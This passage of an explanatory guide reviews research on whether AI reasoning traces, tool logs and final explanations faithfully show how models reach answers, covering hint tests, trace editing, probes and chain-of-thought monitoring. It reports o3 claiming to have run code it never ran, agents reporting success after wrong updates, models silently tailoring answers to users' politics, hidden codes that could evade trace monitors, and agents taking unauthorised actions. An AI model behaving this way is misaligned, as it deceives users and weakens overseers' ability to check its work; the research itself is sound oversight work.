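Evaluations should also report the share of questions on which the model called a tool. In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the right tools for each of several thousand mathematics problems. It called a tool on only 3.9% of them and scored 99.2%. Corrupting every tool's output could have lowered that score by no more than 3.9 points, so the model would have looked resistant to bad tools mainly because it rarely used them. The four-case formula applies only to questions on which the model called a tool.

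The evaluator can then put the measured values into the formula and compare the prediction with the score from the run with real returns. If the prediction is 90.2% and the actual score is 91.7%, the model may be accepting only 30% of the tool's natural errors, compared with 60% of the planted ones, because the natural errors are easier to spot. If the actual score is well below the prediction, the model may be misusing returns that it accepts, or the question may need several returns, whereas the formula assumes that one settles the answer. If a question needs three returns and each is independently right 98% of the time, all three are right only 94% of the time.

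Repeating the runs after an upgrade shows what caused a gain. If a new depth estimator raises the score from 90.2% to 96.4% while *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* stay the same, the whole gain comes from the estimator. The evaluator still has to measure *q* again with the new tool, because its remaining mistakes may be less obvious and so harder for the model to catch.

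## What can the reasoning trace show, and what can it not?

Most people who judge a model's reasoning can't change what its tools return. They have only the records of a run, and different records support different conclusions.

### Four records of one run

| Record | Who produces it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool log | The harness | Which calls the model made and what came back | Whether a return affected the answer |
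| Reasoning trace | The model, before it answers | Which steps the model wrote down, including ideas it dropped | Whether those steps produced the answer |
| Final explanation | The model, with its answer or when a user asks later | What the model told the user | Whether the events it describes took place |
| Activations | The network, as it computes | Which information is present inside the model | Whether the model uses that information |

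In the earlier example of the triangle with sides of 13, 14 and 15, the log contains a few lines of Python and the returned value, 8.125. The trace contains the formula for the radius, and the final explanation mentions Heron's formula. All three could be exactly the same whether the model relied on the interpreter or remembered the radius from training and called Python anyway. It might remember the radius because this triangle is common in textbooks. Telling the two cases apart requires changing the value the tool returns, as in the tests of Visual Evidence Gain.

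The trace and the final explanation also deserve different amounts of trust. A model writes the trace before the answer, so the trace can at least influence it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier research finding that "thinking drafts" may be more faithful than the output users see.

### Code that never ran

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed to have run code, although it had no code tool in these tests. When one user asked for a random prime number, o3 gave a long number, said it had tested it with a Python program, and included supposed output from the program. The number was divisible by 3. When the user pointed this out, o3 attributed the mistake to a copying error and said it had lost the real prime. In other conversations, it claimed to have run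 calculations on its own laptop.

Transluce suggested several causes, including that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns of the conversation. When a user asked how it had found a number, the model no longer had the text that showed how, and it made up a plausible account.

A reader can settle a case like this by checking the tool log, which contains no call. Without the log, it is hard to tell, because o3 can run Python in ChatGPT and the same explanation would sometimes be true. o3 is now an old model, and newer ones may invent tool use less often.

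### What the agent leaves behind

Another way to check agents that change records is to look at the records afterwards. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who wants a request for a quiet room added to a hotel booking. The agent looks up the reservation and reports that it has added it, but the field for special requests is still empty.

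ThinkingBox is a test environment that grades an agent by the final state of a database. Each of its 507 tasks starts from a fixed set of records, and a simulated user supplies further details when the agent asks. A program then compares the final records with the required result. The agent can pass with any sequence of tool calls, but it fails if a change is missing, wrong or extra. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message, for example for a warning that the hotel can't guarantee the room.

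*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failed runs by their main visible fault. On average, 79.9% involved a tool error or failed lookup from which the agent did not recover. In another 10.3%, a call to change records succeeded but left them wrong, for example by updating the wrong customer, and the agent sometimes reported success. These runs are the hardest to catch from a log because every call can look normal.

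The share of runs that end in a wrong update varies widely between models. About 81% of o3-pro's runs failed, and 27.8% of those failures were wrong updates, which comes to roughly 22% of all its runs. The same calculation gives 0.8% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures don't measure how often agents make false reports, since an agent can make a wrong update without claiming success, and can claim success after other kinds of failure.

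One successful run's transcript is also weak evidence that the next run will succeed. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts but passed all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of tasks. Microsoft reports that GPT-5.4 had nearly the same single-attempt score but passed all 20 attempts on 25.3% of tasks and at least one of 20 on 91.1%.

*Agent-Diff* (2026) applies the same principle to copies of Slack, Google Calendar and other office services, by comparing their state before and after the run. Grading the end state is the right test of whether the agent did the job, but it provides no evidence about the reasoning, because an agent can reach the correct state by a lucky guess.

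### Planting a hint

Researchers have two main ways to test whether a trace is faithful. They add something to the prompt that they know will affect the answer and check whether the trace mentions it, or they edit the trace and check whether the answer changes.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts. In one test, they arranged the sample questions so that the right option was always (A). Models often switched to (A) on the next question and justified it without mentioning the pattern.

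*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic, applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. When the model switched to the hinted answer, its trace mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

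Similar faults occur without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and gives a different argument each time, at least one argument can't be the real reason for its answer. Models trained to reason did better but still had some of these faults.

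### Hints that arrive through a tool

A newer study tests what happens when information comes from a tool, as it often does for agents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions where an answer could be slanted to please the user. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also sees material that reveals the user's politics, worded identically whether it appears in the user's message or in a tool's output. This material is either a plain summary or raw documents, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the preference.

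The measure is stricter than in the earlier studies. A trace passes only if it contains a decision to tailor the answer, not merely a mention of the preference. The main result is the share of all answers that follow the preference with no such decision in the trace:

unrecorded following = share that follow × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those have a recorded decision, unrecorded following is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

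All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also followed the preference without recording the decision 3 to 21 percentage points more often when it came through a tool. They recorded the decision less often, too, when they had to infer the preference from raw documents.

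Coincidental matches could explain part of the gap between tool returns and user messages. Each preference has two sides, so an answer can match the user's side by chance, and then there is no decision to record. Models followed 58% of the plain summaries in user messages but only 43% of the raw documents in tool returns. If tool returns influenced their answers less, a larger share of the matches there would be coincidences. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the added material, but they can't eliminate it.

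Telling models in the prompt to state the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably help. The gap narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models more often followed user messages without recording that they had.

The researchers also had GPT-5.6-Luna read the transcripts and score how far each answer had been tailored to the preference. It scored an answer that followed the preference higher than one that did not 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On this task, access to the trace in addition to the question and answer improved detection by one or two points when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool.

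### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can use hint tests to find what a trace leaves out, and they can edit a trace to find whether its text affects the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. In many cases the model still gave the same answer, which suggests that the answer did not depend on the text.

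When free-form reasoning is edited, it is often unclear what the answer should then be. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (*Breaking the Chain*, 2026) avoid this problem by choosing tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the answer. In one task, the model grades a response to a chemistry question by filling in a checklist and adding up the points.

Suppose the checklist has four items worth 3, 2, 2 and 1 points. The model marks them true, true, false and true, and gives a grade of 6. The researchers change the second item to false and ask for the grade again. A model that uses the checklist should now answer 4. If it still answers 6, it must have based the grade on something else, such as a direct impression of the student's answer.

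The researchers tested 12 open-weight models on this task and three others. They measured how often the answer matched the model's own intermediate result, and how often it matched both before and after the edit. The published scores imply the following average drops from the first rate to the second.

| Task | Intermediate result | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist with points | 18 points |
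| Checking claims | Yes-or-no answers to smaller questions | 24 points |
| Checking statements against a table | Database query | 7 points |
| Predicting a program's output | Values of variables at each step | 24 points |

The small drop in the third row isn't reassuring, because the models' answers rarely matched their own queries to begin with.

Qwen3-235B, the largest model, had the largest drop on program output. Its answers matched its own list of values 74% of the time, but matched both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. Somov and colleagues conclude that strong models work out the output directly from the program, without using the list.

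Ignoring the edited value may be sensible, since it contradicted the program and input that were still in the prompt. A person who found a wrong number in a page of working might well ignore it and recalculate. The experiment shows that the list did not control the answer, which matters to anyone who plans to steer a model by correcting its reasoning trace. It doesn't show that the model misrepresented how it reached its original answer.

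The tests have other limits. The Qwen3 models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, and the standard prompt did not warn models that someone might edit their notes. Adding a warning had mixed results. Training on examples that followed the edits worked better for one model's grading, raising matches both before and after the edit from 52% to 73%.

### Handing the last step to a tool

Somov and colleagues then gave the last step to a tool. In the grading task, the model now passes the checklist to a program that adds up the points, and the program's output is the answer. The experiment then tests whether the model sends the edited checklist or the original one.

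The drop fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and task, but two small models still had drops of 26 and 18 points on chemistry grading. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the starting values in this comparison don't always match those in the main results. For Qwen3-8B on claim checking, the two starting values are 63 and 41 points, though the result with the tool is close to zero either way.

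The improvement has two possible reasons. The tool removes the arithmetic, which a model might get wrong even when it uses the checklist, and it prevents the model from giving an answer that ignores the checklist. The tool does both at once, so this comparison alone can't separate them, but the earlier scores help. On chemistry grading, Qwen3-8B's grade matched the checklist 63% of the time before the edit and 71% after it, so many of its failures were probably mistakes in addition. On program output, Qwen3-235B fell from 74% to 17%, which is hard to explain by arithmetic errors, since continuing from a changed value is about as difficult as continuing from the original one.

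Handing the last step to the tool made the system's answer follow the written record. This is useful because a teacher who corrects a checklist item can now expect the grade to change. But using the tool did not make the model's own reasoning more faithful in a wider sense. A model could still decide on a grade first and fill in the checklist to match, and the tool would add up those points just as accurately.

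### Reading and steering a decision to call a tool

A model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token, offer evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether the model is about to call a tool, from a weighted sum of these numbers.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, used probes to study why models make wrong choices about when to call tools. They counted a tool as necessary for a model if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. By this definition, four small models made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of 4,000 arithmetic problems, where the tool was a calculator, and on 30.8% to 41.8% of 817 factual questions, where it was a search engine. On arithmetic,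 Qwen3-8B made needless calls on 38.2% of problems, whereas Llama-3.2-3B failed to make a necessary call on 39.0%.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both worked fairly well on arithmetic, but the necessity probe was weaker on factual questions. When the model made the wrong choice about calling a tool, the necessity probe was usually right. They call this a "knowing-doing gap", in which the model's activations indicate that it needs a tool but it doesn't call one.

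The probes were also more accurate than the models' own reports. When asked directly whether they needed a tool, the models gave answers that were barely related to whether they did. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every factual question. Asking also changed what the models did next in up to 49% of cases, so the question interfered with the behaviour it was meant to reveal.

The evidence that the model "knows" when it needs a tool is correlational. A probe finds a pattern in the activations that tends to occur when a tool is necessary, but the model may not use that pattern. For example, models are more likely to get long sums wrong, and the activations will also reflect a sum's length, so the necessity probe could be detecting length rather than a judgement about the model's own ability. The probe's weaker results on factual questions fit this explanation, because a question's wording gives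 little clue to how hard it is.

The researchers also intervened on the decision to call a tool. The weights of the call probe define a direction in the space of activations, from "no call" towards "call". In cases where the model had made the wrong choice, they pushed its activations along this line, towards the right choice, while it was running. This method, called steering, stopped 94.5% to 100% of needless calls and produced 66.2% to 100% of missing ones, depending on the model and the questions. The question and the network were the same as before, so the push must have caused the change.

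The causal result covers only the call direction. Cheng and colleagues did not steer along the necessity direction, arguing that nobody can observe whether a model's belief has changed. Steering along it and counting the tool calls would still test whether the signal feeds into the decision. They expect the link to be weak, since the two directions are almost at right angles in the late layers, just before the model starts to write. They also found the directions nearly at right angles in a 70-billion-parameter model.

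The necessity probe is useful even if it proves little about belief, because the harness can act on its signal whether or not the model uses it. When the harness forced or blocked calls according to the probe's predictions, Qwen3-8B's wrong choices on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

### When the text has to carry information

The hint experiments may make traces seem less informative than they are. Following a hint takes almost no computation, so the model doesn't need to write about it. But a standard language model performs a fixed number of layers of computation for each token, so if a problem needs more sequential steps than those layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

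One of the arithmetic problems in Cheng and colleagues' set is 94 + 40 × 50 − 24 × 87. Suppose a model that can't solve it in one go writes 2,000 for the first product and 2,088 for the second, then answers 6. Its answer then depends on the two products it wrote. An experimenter can test this by changing 2,000 to 2,100 in the text and checking whether the answer becomes 106.

Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) developed this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. If a harmful plan is too complicated to work out without writing, a monitor that reads the trace has a good chance of finding it. Davies and Bearman (2026) give an example in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. After OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its trace-monitoring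 system would probably have caught them if it had been running.

The argument has limits even for hard tasks. Davies and Bearman list three ways in which a trace can mislead, and each needs its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. Planted hints can reveal this.
- Writing may give the model extra computation while the words themselves don't reflect it. Researchers can edit or remove parts of the text and check whether the answer suffers.
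- The words may carry a hidden code. If rewording the trace without changing its meaning lowers accuracy, the exact wording was doing some of the work.

Fewer tasks also now require a model to write out its reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it is better than earlier models at controlling what its reasoning contains when told to. Press reports describe a design that repeats some internal computation before each token, which would reduce the need for written reasoning, but OpenAI has not fully confirmed this.

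Other developers have reported smaller changes. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but still legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, although less of it in its more powerful models. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the tests differ too much to compare.

A trace can expose a gap in the argument, as with the numerical searches in PyMath, even if it doesn't reveal what produced the answer.

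### Summaries in place of traces

Developers often show users a summary of the reasoning and withhold the original, because competitors could train their own models on the full text and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

A summary of a reasoning trace is a new text, usually written by a model, and it can omit details that an evaluator needs. For example, a full trace might contain the sentence "the search result suggests the user is conservative, so I'll lean that way", while the summary reads "considered the user's background and weighed both sides". An evaluator who sees only the summary would wrongly conclude that the model never recorded its decision to lean that way. An evaluator could also make the opposite error and credit the model with an orderly argument when the full trace contains a confused series of attempts.

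Outside researchers also can't run most of the tests above if they have only summaries. They can't insert a mistake into the hidden original or reword it to look for a code. They also can't check whether the original is still readable, or notice if the model has begun to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend that developers give the original traces to qualified outsiders, such as evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, along with relevant details of how the model is built. Several developers already gave original traces to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot assessment in early 2026.
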